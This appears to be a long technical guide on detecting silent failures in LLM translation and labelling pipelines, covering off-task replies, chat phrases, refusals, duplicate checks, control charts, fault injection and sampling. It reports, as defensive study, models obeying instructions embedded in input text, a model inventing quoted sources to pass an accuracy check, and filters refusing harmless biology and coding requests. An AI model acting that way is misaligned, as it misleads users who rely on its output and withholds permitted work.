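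These models date from 2024 or earlier, and every input was chosen to distract them, so the figures don't predict how often a current model would fail on a shop's texts. Models did much better on short questions, even in 2024. In *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024) asked general-purpose models to translate questions from a question-answering test, with four example translations in the prompt. An LLM judge labelled 92% of the outputs as translations and 6% as answers.

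Even the 6% is probably too high. The same judge labelled 7% of the output from commercial online translation services as answers, although practically all of it ended with a question mark. Among the general-purpose models, 98% of outputs also ended with one, so most of the supposed answers were probably translations that the judge had mislabelled.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models on more ordinary work, editing documents over many steps. In 3.0% of steps (1.7% for the ten best models), the model didn't carry out the instruction, returned nothing or made up its output. In another 16.7%, it carried out only part of the instruction. A pipeline that looks only for completely off-task replies would miss these partial failures.

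A related failure occurs when a model follows instructions inside its input instead of doing its task. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin et al., 2026) examines models that write questions and answers about documents to produce training data. When a document contained a passage that looked like an instruction, such as a refusal template or a block of policy text, the answering model followed it 88% of the time on average. The problem was worst when the passage conflicted with the task, and in those cases larger models followed it more often than smaller ones. Removing such passages by keyword and pattern matching lowered the average to 13%.

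The shop can't use that remedy for translation because it would delete some of the text to be translated. But the shop can run the same search on its inputs and check the replies to any matching inputs more closely. A customer's "Answer yes or no" is harmless in itself, but an item containing it is more likely to fail.

Some other causes are easier to prevent. In the same study, a small model, Qwen3-4B, left the prompt's template unfilled in 13.8% of its outputs for one set of documents, while the larger Qwen3-32B did so in 0.0% of its outputs for each of the three sets. Examples in the prompt help prevent chat phrases. *Yes-MT's Submission to the Low-Resource Indic Language Translation Shared Task* (2025) reports that 66% of translations came wrapped in extra text when the prompt contained no examples, and 0.18% when it contained ten.

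### Chatbot phrases in academic publications

Academ-AI, a public collection of suspected undeclared AI use in academic publications, shows what self-referential text looks like after it has passed several human readers. Its cases are recognisable mainly by turns of phrase typical of chatbots. They come from journals, conference proceedings and textbooks, including some from highly respected publishers. An analysis of the first 500 cases counted the most common signs:

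| Sign | Share of the 500 cases |
|---|---|
| Addressing the reader as "you", for example to ask for more details | 13.8% |
| "Regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT | 11.6% |
| Describing itself as a language model | 8.6% |
| Warning that it lacks access to relevant data | 8.6% |

In the summary of one medical case report, a sentence about an injury breaks off and is followed by "I'm very sorry, but I don't have access to real-time information". An analysis of 500 publications with such stray phrases found that publishers had corrected or retracted only 15. A newer version covers 768 cases and again finds that very few are corrected. The cases also seem to appear in journals with higher citation scores and publication fees. These journals may be more careless, but they also have more readers, which makes a stray phrase more likely to be reported.

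The collection doesn't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many publications people searched to find these cases. It also leaves out papers whose authors deleted the telltale sentence and kept the rest. Physics World (2026) describes an analysis of more than 5.2 million papers in 5,000 journals that found a dramatic rise in the use of AI for writing. Dividing the collection's 768 cases by that total wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because the cases didn't come from a search of those papers and the analysis estimates all AI use, including careful use.

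The shop is in a better position because it has every reply in its database. If it searches 100,000 translations for chat phrases and confirms 300 matches by reading them, it knows that at least 0.3% of the translations contain such a phrase. But it should adapt the phrases to its own pipeline. "Regenerate response" came from people copying text from a web page, so it won't appear in API replies unless it was in the input.

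### Checking language, length and overlap

The simplest checks take very little computation, so the program can run them on every item. *Language identification* software compares a text's letter patterns with those of known languages and gives each language a probability. For the bench question, it should catch the English comment, the copied question and the Dutch translation. It can't catch the answer or the request for missing text, because both are in German. "Ja" is too short to identify reliably.

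The check is useful even if the pipeline already scores translation quality. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) warns that COMET, a widely used quality metric, doesn't penalise the wrong language and may score a Russian translation highly when the request was for Ukrainian.

A reply can also change language partway through. In *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025), one supposed Czech translation begins "Prior to becoming a Volunteer, I was a" before switching to Czech. Software that assigns one language to the whole text may miss a single untranslated sentence in a long reply, so the program should check long replies sentence by sentence.

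The program should also apply a threshold to each reply rather than to an average. *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) calculates an off-target rate by subtracting the probability of the requested language from 1 and averaging over all sentences. The model Tower-7B scored 6.07% for German. That could mean that about 6 sentences in 100 were in the wrong language, or that the software was about 94% sure that each sentence was in German.

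The *length ratio* is the length of the reply divided by the length of the input. The correct translation of the bench question has 57 characters and the original has 47, so the ratio is 1.2. If the shop accepts ratios between 0.5 and 2, this check catches "Ja" but not the full answer, which has 70 characters and a ratio of 1.5. The shop should set the range for each language pair from a sample of good translations, because a Chinese translation, for instance, usually has far fewer characters than its English original.

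A length check works much better for long inputs. In the experiment by Hwang and colleagues, the passages that ended with a question averaged about 740 to 900 tokens, depending on the task, while most of the outputs had fewer than 200. It would have flagged most of those failures without a judge.

*Overlap* is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the input. The correct translation shares 2 of its 10 words with the question, "HB-140" and "Winter", while the copied question shares all of its words. Flagging replies with an overlap above one half catches the copy but none of the other seven. This rule would also flag a correct translation of a text that is the same in both languages, such as a list of model numbers.

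When the task keeps the text in one language, the test is reversed. A proofread text should share most of its words with the original, so low overlap is suspicious. In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o was asked to proofread a request for a JavaScript function and instead wrote the function, which would share very little text with the request.

For seeded items, the program can check whether the reply is closer to a known translation or to a known answer. Miceli-Barone and Sun did this with two standard similarity measures. With chrF++, which mainly compares short sequences of characters, 93% of the general-purpose models' outputs were closer to the translation than to any answer. With BLEU, which compares word sequences, only 69% were. The judge and the question marks suggest that nearly all of these outputs were translations, so BLEU seems poorly suited to texts this short.

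### Requiring a detail from the input

Some parts of an input, such as model numbers, prices, web addresses and names, should appear unchanged in the reply. The program can extract "HB-140" from the question and search for it in the reply. It can also use Miceli-Barone and Sun's question mark heuristic, which checks whether a translated question still ends with a question mark. Since a customer may add something after the question, the shop should look for a question mark anywhere in the reply.

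The table shows which of the eight replies each check would catch.

| Reply | Language | Length | Overlap | "HB-140" | Question mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Obeys an instruction | Unreliable | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asks for missing input | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Comments on the prompt | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adds chat phrases | No | No | No | No | No |
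| Leaves a placeholder | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Copies the input | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Switches language | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Only the question-mark check catches the answer about the bench. If the customer had written "Please tell me if I can leave the HB-140 bench outside", the answer would pass all five checks. Many inputs contain no model number or other distinctive detail. When an input does contain one, a good translation may change its form, for instance from "$1,200.50" to "1.200,50 $", so the program should allow for these variations before it compares the input with the output.

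Another option is to require the model to copy the first few words of the input exactly into one field and put the translation in another. This works for any text, and it also catches replies that the program has attached to the wrong input. But it shows only that the model had access to the text, since a model can copy the words correctly and then answer a question in the text instead of translating it.

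*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) reports results for a check of this kind. Models had to repeat a fixed sentence. Over 1,251 cases, a simple text search found the sentence in 86.2% of replies, and an LLM judge rated the model as willing to do the task in 85.9%. These similar totals don't show that both methods flagged the same replies. The search marked 13.8% of replies as failures and the judge marked 14.1%, so the two could have disagreed on up to 27.9%.

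### Comparing meaning

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. A model trained on several languages gives an English sentence and its German translation similar lists. The program treats each list as a vector and usually computes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the vectors for the input and the reply, and a value near 1 means the texts are very similar. The program flags replies whose value is below some threshold.

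The request for missing text and the comment about formal German should get low scores, because neither is about benches or winter. The answer is about the same bench in the same season, so its score may be close to that of a correct translation. A translation into Dutch should also score highly, and the copied question gets the maximum score of 1. Embeddings are good at detecting a change of subject, but not at distinguishing a correct translation from other texts about the same subject.

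Embedding similarity checks also miss small additions. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) report on detecting extra text in commercial translation. In one example, the original mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", and the Dutch version adds that the program is North Korea's. Vasileva and Sim tested LaBSE, an embedding model for comparing sentences across languages, on additions like this and found it inadequate.

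Their alternative uses *word alignment*, which matches each word in the translation to its counterpart in the original. The program flags a reply if two or more consecutive words have no counterpart. In the bench example, this should catch the chat phrases, since "Gerne! Hier ist die Übersetzung" matches nothing in the question. It should also catch the answer, because "ist wetterfest und" ("is weatherproof and") has no counterpart either.

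Vasileva and Sim adapted a model trained to score translation quality so that it could detect extra text, then compared it with alignment. The table shows results for some of their test sets.

| Test set | Alignment: precision | Alignment: recall | Quality model: precision | Quality model: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translations with artificial chat phrases added | 100% | 100% | 100% | 22% |
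| Failures from a public translation competition | 89% | 100% | 86% | 80% |
| Failures collected during the company's own development work | 20% | 34% | 98% | 54% |
| Additions of a few words | 22% | 77% | 100% | 18% |

The 100% precision for chat phrases means little, because every item in that set contained one. The competition set is more realistic, with 54 failures (mostly refusals and explanations) among 4,901 translations. Alignment found all 54 with about 7 false alarms. However, human reviewers had given every good translation in this set a perfect score, so ordinary ones would probably cause more false alarms.

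The two methods also find different failures. Counting a reply as a failure when either method flagged it raised recall on the development set to 75%, but precision was only 36%.

Alignment found 17 of the 22 small additions but also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had not marked. Some false alarms occur because one English word needs several in the other language. For example, "get" became three words in Italian, and "leave" in the bench question becomes "stehen lassen" in German. Others come from helpful expansions, such as "New South Wales" for "NSW", although Vasileva and Sim attribute only 3 of the 59 to this. The five missed additions were each one word long. Flagging single unmatched words would have caught them, but it caused too many false alarms.

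### Asking whether the reply does the task

An LLM judge that sees both the input and the reply can, in principle, recognise all eight failures. It works best with specific questions. To check a multiple-choice problem translated into French, Hwang and colleagues had the judge decide whether the text was in French, whether it was still in multiple-choice format and whether any options were missing. The answers had to be yes, yes and no. For the bench question, the shop could use four questions:

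1. Is the reply in German?
2. Is it a question, like the original?
3. Does it ask the same thing about the same product?
4. Does it contain anything that isn't in the original?

The answer about the bench fails the second question, and the reply with the placeholder fails the third. The reply with chat phrases fails only the fourth, which signals to the program that the reply may contain a usable translation.

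The judge should report off-task replies separately from translation errors. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) prompts the judge to list errors and, separately, to flag output that is "not a translation at all". Without the flag, a clumsy translation and a reply that answers a question instead of translating it might both receive a low score, and a threshold on that score would reject both.

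Separate flags also help when a reply does two things at once. The judge in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) records whether a reply refuses, asks for clarification or gives an answer, and a reply can get more than one of these labels. A reply that translates the question and then asks whether the shop prefers formal German would count as both an answer and a request for clarification. With a single label, the program would either discard a good translation or publish the model's question.

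A judge can be wrong about simple cases, as the mislabelled output of the online translation services suggests. Miceli-Barone and Sun acknowledge that none of their measures always distinguishes a translation from an answer, and they combine several. Newer judges should do better, but combining them with simpler checks is still useful because those checks make different mistakes. If the judge labels a reply an answer, the shop could automatically reject it when the question mark is also missing, and have a person review it when the question mark is there. Some of the reviewed replies will be real answers that end with an offer such as "Can I help with anything else?"

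### When to trim and when to reject

If a reply contains a good translation and a chat phrase, the program can remove the phrase instead of sending another request to the model. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), a study of response length, distinguishes the minimal answer from conversational additions such as "I hope that helps!" Trimming is safe when the addition is clearly separate from the answer and the answer is complete without it.

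The rule for trimming extra text has to fit the task. *Prompting LLMs* (2025) reports that extra text in translations usually came after a line break. The researchers told the models to output only the translation and ignored everything after the break. This works when the translation is a single sentence and any comments follow it on a new line. If the reply begins with "Here is the translation:" on its own line, the rule would keep the introduction and delete the translation. It would also cut a translation of several paragraphs down to the first.

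For the bench question, the shop could remove "Gerne! Hier ist die Übersetzung:" when the reply starts with it and the input doesn't contain it. The program should then run every check again on the remaining text. If no translation followed the phrase, this text would be an empty string, which the program has to treat as a failure.

The shop should reject a reply if trimming it would require a choice or hide a serious problem. In an example from Vasileva and Sim, the text "1/3" came back with a note that it needed no translation, followed by an alternative in Japanese. A program can't determine which version to keep. The shop should also reject a reply with an apology in the middle of a sentence, because part of the answer may be missing. If a reply includes a statement that the model had no access to the product's details, any description that follows is probably made up, and deleting the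 statement would remove the only warning.

A stray phrase can also be a clue to other faults, which remain if only the phrase is deleted. In one Academ-AI case, the words "regenerate response" appeared in the reference list of a published article. The journal's editors then examined the whole list and found that 18 of the 76 references didn't seem to exist.

In a batch run, chat phrases are weaker evidence of this kind. When two-thirds of a model's translations come with an introduction, as in the Yes-MT experiments, the introduction is a poor guide to the quality of any one translation. The shop can test this by having someone compare 100 translations that had an introduction trimmed with 100 that needed no trimming. If the trimmed ones contain more errors, the shop should reject replies with introductions instead of trimming them. Until it has run the test, it should keep each original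 reply and mark the item as trimmed so that it can find those translations later.

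## Checking the whole batch and monitoring changes over time

The shop can find some failures only by comparing replies with each other or today's totals with earlier ones. For example, a judge that checks one title at a time would probably accept "Quality Wooden Furniture" for a bench, but if 400 different products have that title, the model almost certainly didn't use their details. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations can reliably assess output quality beyond error rates and response times.

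### Patterns within one batch

| Pattern | Failure it can expose | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The same reply to different inputs | A stock refusal, an error string, a default value or an unfilled template | One product with two stock numbers |
| Nearly the same reply to different inputs | Refusals that differ only in a name or number | Several colours of one product |
| A cluster of very short replies | Answers such as "Ja", or fragments from a faulty parser | Very short inputs |
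| Many replies of exactly the same length | A fixed message, or a database column that cuts off long text | Codes with a fixed format |
| A jump in one label or in nulls | A default value after failed calls, or a schema with no way to decline | A real change in the inputs |

Exact duplicates are the easiest to find. The program removes differences in case and spacing, groups identical replies, and lists the groups with the most distinct inputs first. Someone can then judge 400 identical titles by reading one. This check works in any language and needs no phrase list, but it is useless for a labelling task, where thousands of items should have the same reply.

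Many outputs of exactly the same length can be a sign that text was cut off after the model finished. For example, if the title column holds 80 characters, the database may cut every longer title to 80. The stop reason is still "end_turn", but a chart of title lengths has a spike at exactly 80.

The program can also count the model's actions, such as tool calls. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a service at the chipmaker Infineon that extracts values from component datasheets. During testing, one model passed the accuracy check on every item without opening a datasheet and invented the passages it quoted as sources. A setting that enforced the output format had blocked its tool calls. Someone discovered this by reading a log, but a count of zero tool calls for the whole run would have shown it immediately.

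### Finding near-duplicates

Suppose the title column contains these three replies:

- A: "No details available for item 4471"
- B: "No details available for item 8820"
- C: "Oak bench available for garden use"

A and B are refusals, but they contain neither an apology nor the word "I". The program can group them in four steps:

1. It converts the replies to lower case and removes punctuation.
2. It splits each reply into overlapping two-word sequences. A becomes "no details", "details available", "available for", "for item" and "item 4471". B has the same first four and ends with "item 8820". C becomes "oak bench", "bench available", "available for", "for garden" and "garden use".
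3. For any two replies, it divides the number of sequences they share by the number of different sequences they contain together. This ratio is the *Jaccard index*. A and B share 4 of 6, which gives 0.67. C shares only "available for" with each of them, 1 of 9, which gives 0.11.
4. It links replies that score above a threshold, such as 0.5. A and B form a group, and C stays on its own.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands models recommend, lists the same index as a way to compare repeated answers.

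Checking 100,000 titles against each other would take about 5 billion comparisons. A technique called *MinHash* avoids most of them. A hash function turns each two-word sequence into an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each reply. Each of the 6 sequences in A and B is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the two replies' minimums match only if that sequence is one of the 4 they share. The chance of a match is therefore 4/6, the same as the Jaccard index.

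The program repeats this with 100 hash functions and divides the results into 20 sets of five. It compares two replies in full only if all five numbers match in at least one set. The chance of this is about 94% for A and B (1 − (1 − 0.67⁵)²⁰) and about 0.03% for A and C.

The titles of a white bench and a grey bench will also be near-duplicates. To rule out such pairs, the program can compute the same index for the product records. A group is suspicious when its titles are alike but its records are not.

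### Shifts in labels

*The Dice Roll Method* also describes two standard tests for a change in a batch's overall pattern. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits lengths. For every possible length, it compares the share of replies up to that length in two batches, and it reports the largest difference. The Population Stability Index (PSI) suits labels:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *e*) ln(*a*/*e*)

Here *e* is a label's usual share, *a* is its share in the new batch, and the sum covers all labels.

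The PSI can miss a serious failure. Suppose the shop's 20,000 safety reports are usually 80% "low", 15% "medium" and 5% "high". One day a fifth of the scans are blank, and the model rates all of those "low". The shares become 84%, 12% and 4%, and the PSI is only 0.011. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable, so the shop would accept 4,000 ratings based on blank scans.

A test that accounts for the number of items does better. If the reports are otherwise similar from batch to batch, chance alone should rarely move the share of "low" by more than 0.85 percentage points, so a rise of four points is a clear warning. But the 300 blank scans in the earlier example would raise the share by only 0.3 points, which the test would probably miss, so a status field that lets the model report a blank scan is still necessary.

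### Refusal rates by group

An overall refusal rate can hide a group in which most items fail. Suppose 1,200 of the shop's 2,000 refusals concern 2,000 products from a new supplier, whose file has an empty description column. The refusal rate is 60% for that supplier and 0.8% for everything else. Refusal rates can differ just as much by subject. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, far above the model's overall fallback rates.

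A team should calculate the rate of detected failures separately for each input type, language, prompt version and serving model. A high rate for one input type suggests missing data or a safety filter for that subject. A rate of zero in one language may mean that the detector doesn't recognise refusals in that language. A jump that starts with a new prompt version suggests that the new wording caused it. A difference between serving models can show that a fallback model handles the task differently.

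### Control limits for a rate

Refusal rates vary from day to day by chance. A *control chart* plots the rate over time with an upper and a lower limit, and a rate outside the limits needs an explanation. The usual formula is

limits = *p* ± 3√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the normal rate, *n* is the number of items in each batch, and the square root is the standard deviation that chance alone would produce.

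Suppose the shop processes 5,000 items a day and normally flags 2% of them as refusals. The square root of 0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000 is 0.00198, or about 0.2 percentage points. Three times that is 0.6 points, so the limits are about 1.4% and 2.6%. A day with 71 to 129 refusals is within them.

If the true rate rises to 3%, the chart has about a 95% chance of detecting it on the first day. If it rises to 2.5%, the chance is about a third each day, and a rise to 2.2% could go unnoticed for a month. A running total is better at finding small, lasting changes. Each day the program adds the number of refusals minus 105, and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. The total keeps returning to zero at the normal rate of 100 refusals a day, but at 110 a day it grows by about 5 a day until it passes an alarm level.

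*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring as a search for a change point. It regards a shift in refusal behaviour as a change of regime rather than a set of isolated errors. A lower alarm threshold detects the change sooner but causes more false alarms.

The lower limit also matters, because a sudden fall to 0.5% may mean that the provider relaxed a filter or that the refusal detector stopped working. The chart tracks flagged replies, so the shop should calculate a new normal rate whenever it changes the phrase list or the judge's prompt.

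The shop can divide a single run of 100,000 items into 20 blocks of 5,000, in the order it sent them. A fault that lasts for part of the run, like the rate limit that affected Koji's documents, will then appear in a few neighbouring blocks.

### When the formula misleads

The formula assumes that every item has the same chance of being a refusal. Suppose the model refuses 1% of furniture titles and 11% of garden chemical titles. If chemicals are usually 10% of the items, the overall rate is 2%. On a day when they make up 20%, the rate rises to 3% and triggers an alarm, although the model behaves as before.

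A change in the mix can also hide a real problem. If chemicals fall to 5% of the items while their refusal rate doubles to 22%, the overall rate is 2.05%, well within the limits. A separate chart for each group avoids both errors. But the formula works poorly for small groups. With 50 items a day and a normal rate of 2%, four refusals exceed the upper limit, and four or more occur by chance on nearly 2% of days.

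The formula also assumes that items are independent. Suppose the 5,000 items are 500 products in ten colours each, and the model either writes titles for all ten colours of a product or refuses all ten. The batch then contains only 500 independent results, and the correct limits are about 0.1% and 3.9%. The narrower limits calculated for 5,000 independent items would give the shop many false alarms.

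Very large batches cause a similar problem, because the limits become extremely narrow while ordinary differences between days remain. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* gives an example from English hospitals, which recorded how many emergency patients they saw within four hours. With about 280,000 visits a week, the limits are only 0.12 percentage points either side of the 95.3% average, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them.

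The statistician David Laney proposed a correction that measures the variation instead of assuming it. For each batch, the program subtracts the normal rate from the observed rate and divides by the standard deviation from the formula. It then averages the absolute differences between successive results and divides by 1.128, the average difference expected from chance alone. Finally, it multiplies the width of the limits by the resulting factor. For the hospital data, the factor is about 10.6, and all 20 weeks are within the corrected limits. If the shop's factor were 2, its limits would widen to about 0.8% and 3.2%.

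In *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, Laney notes that the correction makes no difference when chance explains all the variation. In a pipeline, though, if the daily variation comes from a fault that appears and disappears, its effects will fall within the wider limits and pass as normal. The shop should look for causes such as a changing product mix before it widens the limits.

### Comparing refusals with fallback replies

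An alert based on server errors never detects a classifier refusal, so Anthropic advises developers to log each refusal and each fallback model's reply as separate events, and to set an alert on the difference between the two counts. For example, if 85 requests are refused and fallback models answer 80 of them, five still have no answer.

The gap can grow even when the filters haven't changed. A programmer may have set up fallbacks for the main requests but not for retries. The fallback model may also be overloaded, in which case Anthropic returns the original refusal, so unanswered requests may become more common at busy times.

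When a fallback succeeds, the final stop reason is no longer "refusal", so a search for that value would miss the first model's refusal. If two models decline before a third answers, there are two refusals and one fallback reply for one answered request. Counting requests instead of attempts avoids counting that request more than once. Anthropic's batch service has no automatic fallback, so the shop should make the comparison after it has resubmitted the refused items.

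### When the provider changes its filters

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology filter on Claude Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had deliberately launched the model in June with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules to allow more harmless uses, produced new training data and retrained the filter. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter cut biology-related fallbacks to a less capable model by about 85%, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to that model.

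Suppose a pipeline summarises 5,000 health leaflets a day, and the old filter stopped 400 of them (8%). Cutting that number by 85% would leave 60 (1.2%), far below the lower limit of 6.8%, even though the model name and prompt had stayed the same. Anthropic's figure is an average across its products, so the change in any one pipeline could be larger or smaller. The drop is welcome, but if a fallback model had answered the 400 stopped leaflets, a researcher comparing July with August would partly be comparing two models.

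Filter changes can also raise the rate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) warned that a new classifier, in use from 1 July, would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The rate in a code-review pipeline could therefore have risen in July and fallen in September for reasons unrelated to the pipeline's inputs.

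A counted rate can also rise through better reporting alone, as may have happened in June when Anthropic made its hidden safeguard visible.

Anthropic announced these changes, so a team that noticed a jump could look for the cause. But *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) says that hosted providers rarely reveal version identifiers or detailed update notices, which makes changes in behaviour hard to explain.

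### Seeded items

Seeded items help distinguish a change in the inputs from a change in the model or its filters. The shop might choose 250 products, 200 with complete records and 50 with blank ones, and include them in every run. If the refusal rate jumps for the day's products but not for the seeded items, the inputs probably changed. If it jumps for both, the cause is more likely the prompt, the model or a filter. The shop can also list which seeded items changed from an answer to a refusal.

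*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set like this, rerunning it whenever the provider, model version or settings change, and pausing or reverting the change if reliability drops. The August filter change altered none of the user's settings, so it is safer to include the set in every run. Some seeded items should be close to what a filter blocks, such as pesticide data sheets, because a filter change may not affect titles for oak benches.

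### Planting faults to test the checks

Seeded items test the pipeline with real replies from the model. *Fault injection* tests the checks by planting a failure and seeing whether the right alarm goes off. The shop could use these faults:

| Planted fault | Check that should detect it |
|---|---|
| A normal response containing "I cannot write a title without product details" | Refusal detector |
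| Status 200, stop reason "refusal" and no content | Status checks |
| Status 200, a normal stop reason and an empty string | Empty-text check |
| The text "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" | Error-string patterns |
| The same vague title for 50 different products | Duplicate check |
| A missing line in the results file | Identifier count |
| 100 extra refusals among 5,000 items | Control chart |

A proxy, a program that sits between the pipeline and the provider, can introduce most of these faults without changing the pipeline's code. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built one for models that use external tools. It can alter a few characters, substitute wrong words, return an error, delay a response or never respond. Faults can affect one call, recur in bursts or continue for the rest of the run. The proxy logs each fault, and researchers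 can set it to pass everything through unchanged to check that the proxy itself causes no problems.

They based their mix of faults on bug reports from public software projects, so 71.2% were explicit errors and only 19.1% were wrong or damaged content. This mix is poorly suited to testing checks for silent failures, which people are less likely to notice and report. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026), six models used tools that sometimes failed. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error but 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault, partly because the tools produced some genuine errors. The shop should run its checks on a batch with no planted faults, to see how often they still raise an alarm.

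A planted fault doesn't always cause a failure. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) planted faults in systems that search documents and write answers from them. LLM judges found a fault at the intended step in only 345 of 634 runs, because the system often still worked despite the change. For example, a step that ranked a useful passage lower might still have passed it on to the model. Similarly, if the shop deletes a product's description, the model may still write a good title from the brand and material, and the refusal detector should not flag it.

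The program should therefore confirm that each planted fault took effect before counting a missed alarm. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, the server reports which fault is active, and the test doesn't start unless this matches the plan. Kraishan's software runs a self-test before each experiment to confirm that every fault occurs exactly once and that fault-free runs contain none.

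A perfect score on planted faults can mean little if the faults were made to match the detector's rules. Ye and Lin's detector caught all 50 planted faults, but each fault removed exactly the tool calls that the detector's rules check for. They describe this as recall "by construction" and say they haven't measured how well the detector finds other failures. Similarly, if the shop plants a refusal that contains "cannot" and its phrase list includes that word, an alarm shows only that the check is running. Refusals from earlier runs, or new ones written by someone who hasn't seen the list, are a harder test.

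The shop should give planted and seeded items reserved identifiers, leave them out of its daily rates and delete them before it publishes anything.

### A release rule

The pipeline should write each batch to a holding table and release it only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Every input has exactly one recorded outcome, and the outcomes add up to the number of inputs.
2. The seeded items have their expected results, and the checks have flagged every planted fault that took effect.
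3. The refusal rate, the share of nulls and the share of each label are within their limits, overall and for each group.
4. Someone has read an example from each large group of duplicate or near-duplicate replies.

The table shows invented counts for one day.

| Outcome | Items |
|---|---|
| Accepted | 4,870 |
| Model-written refusal | 96 |
| Classifier refusal | 4 |
| Truncated or empty | 12 |
| Failed request | 15 |
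| No verdict from the judge | 2 |
| Total recorded | 4,999 |
| Inputs sent | 5,000 |

The rate of model-written refusals is 1.9%, well within the limits, but one item has no outcome. The pipeline should hold the batch until someone finds that item, because the same fault may lose 500 items in a later batch.

A count that doesn't add up is always an error, so the program can block the release automatically. A rate outside its limits is weaker evidence of one. Ye and Lin use their warning signals to send runs to a person, not to block them automatically. The shop can do both by holding the batch until someone has read a few dozen flagged items and recorded the cause.

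More charts produce more false alarms. If the formula's assumptions hold, a single chart goes outside its limits by chance on about 0.3% of days, but at least one of 20 independent charts does so on about 5% of days. If the alarm concerns one group, the shop can hold only that group, so a problem with garden chemicals doesn't delay the furniture.

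## Estimating how many failures the checks missed

The narrow filter from the refusal example flagged 6,700 of the shop's 100,000 titles and passed the other 93,300. Suppose someone reads all the flagged titles and finds 1,800 refusals. The filter's precision is then 27%, but its recall is still unknown, because reading the flagged titles doesn't reveal how many refusals passed. The titles that passed might contain 200 more refusals, which would make recall 90%, or 2,000 more, which would make it 47%.

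*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for calculating the possible range of a rate from a set of labels, without assuming anything about the unread items. By that formula, the shop's overall refusal rate could be anywhere from 1.8%, if every title that passed is good, to 95.1%, if every one is a refusal. To narrow the range, someone has to read some of the titles that passed.

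### Reading a sample of the items that passed

A reviewer reads 3,000 titles chosen at random from the 93,300 and finds 6 refusals. The residual failure rate is about 0.2%, which suggests the filter missed about 187 refusals.

Six is a small count, and another sample of 3,000 could easily contain three or ten. A 95% interval gives the range of rates that fit the result. If the true rate were at the upper limit, a sample would contain six or fewer refusals only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower limit, a sample would contain six or more only 2.5% of the time. Here the limits are about 0.07% and 0.44%, or roughly 70 and 400 missed refusals. Estimated recall is 1,800 / (1,800 + 187), or about 91%, with a plausible range of 82% to 96%.

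The formula in most introductory textbooks, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), would give 0.04% to 0.36%. Both ends are too low because the formula assumes a symmetrical distribution. For counts this small, the shop should use an exact binomial interval, which most statistics software can calculate.

The sample has to be random, because the first 3,000 rows might all come from one supplier. If the program draws titles individually from the whole run, the interval is valid even when the refusals are concentrated in a few products. The interval applies only to this run, so a new prompt or model needs a new sample.

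The shop could also save time by reading only a sample of the flagged titles. If 134 of 500 sampled titles are refusals, the full flagged set contains about 1,800 refusals, give or take 250. That margin changes the recall estimate by only one or two percentage points, so the shop should spend most of its reading time on the titles that passed.

### When the sample contains no failures

If the reviewer finds no refusals, the textbook formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which is clearly wrong. The *rule of three* gives a better answer. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random titles are all good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible rate is the one at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

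(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small rates, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The table applies this formula to the shop.

| Titles read, all good | Highest plausible rate | Missed refusals | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 933 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 280 | 87% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 93 | 95% |

Finding no refusals in 300 titles is weak evidence that the filter caught them all. If the filter had missed 200 refusals, a sample of 300 titles would still contain none of them about 53% of the time.

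The same problem affects tests of the models themselves. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a small model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. Typically, neither the original nor the retrained model failed in 2,000 attempts, so the test couldn't show whether the training had helped. By the rule of three, both failure rates were probably below 0.15%. Telling them apart took a few hundred thousand attempts.

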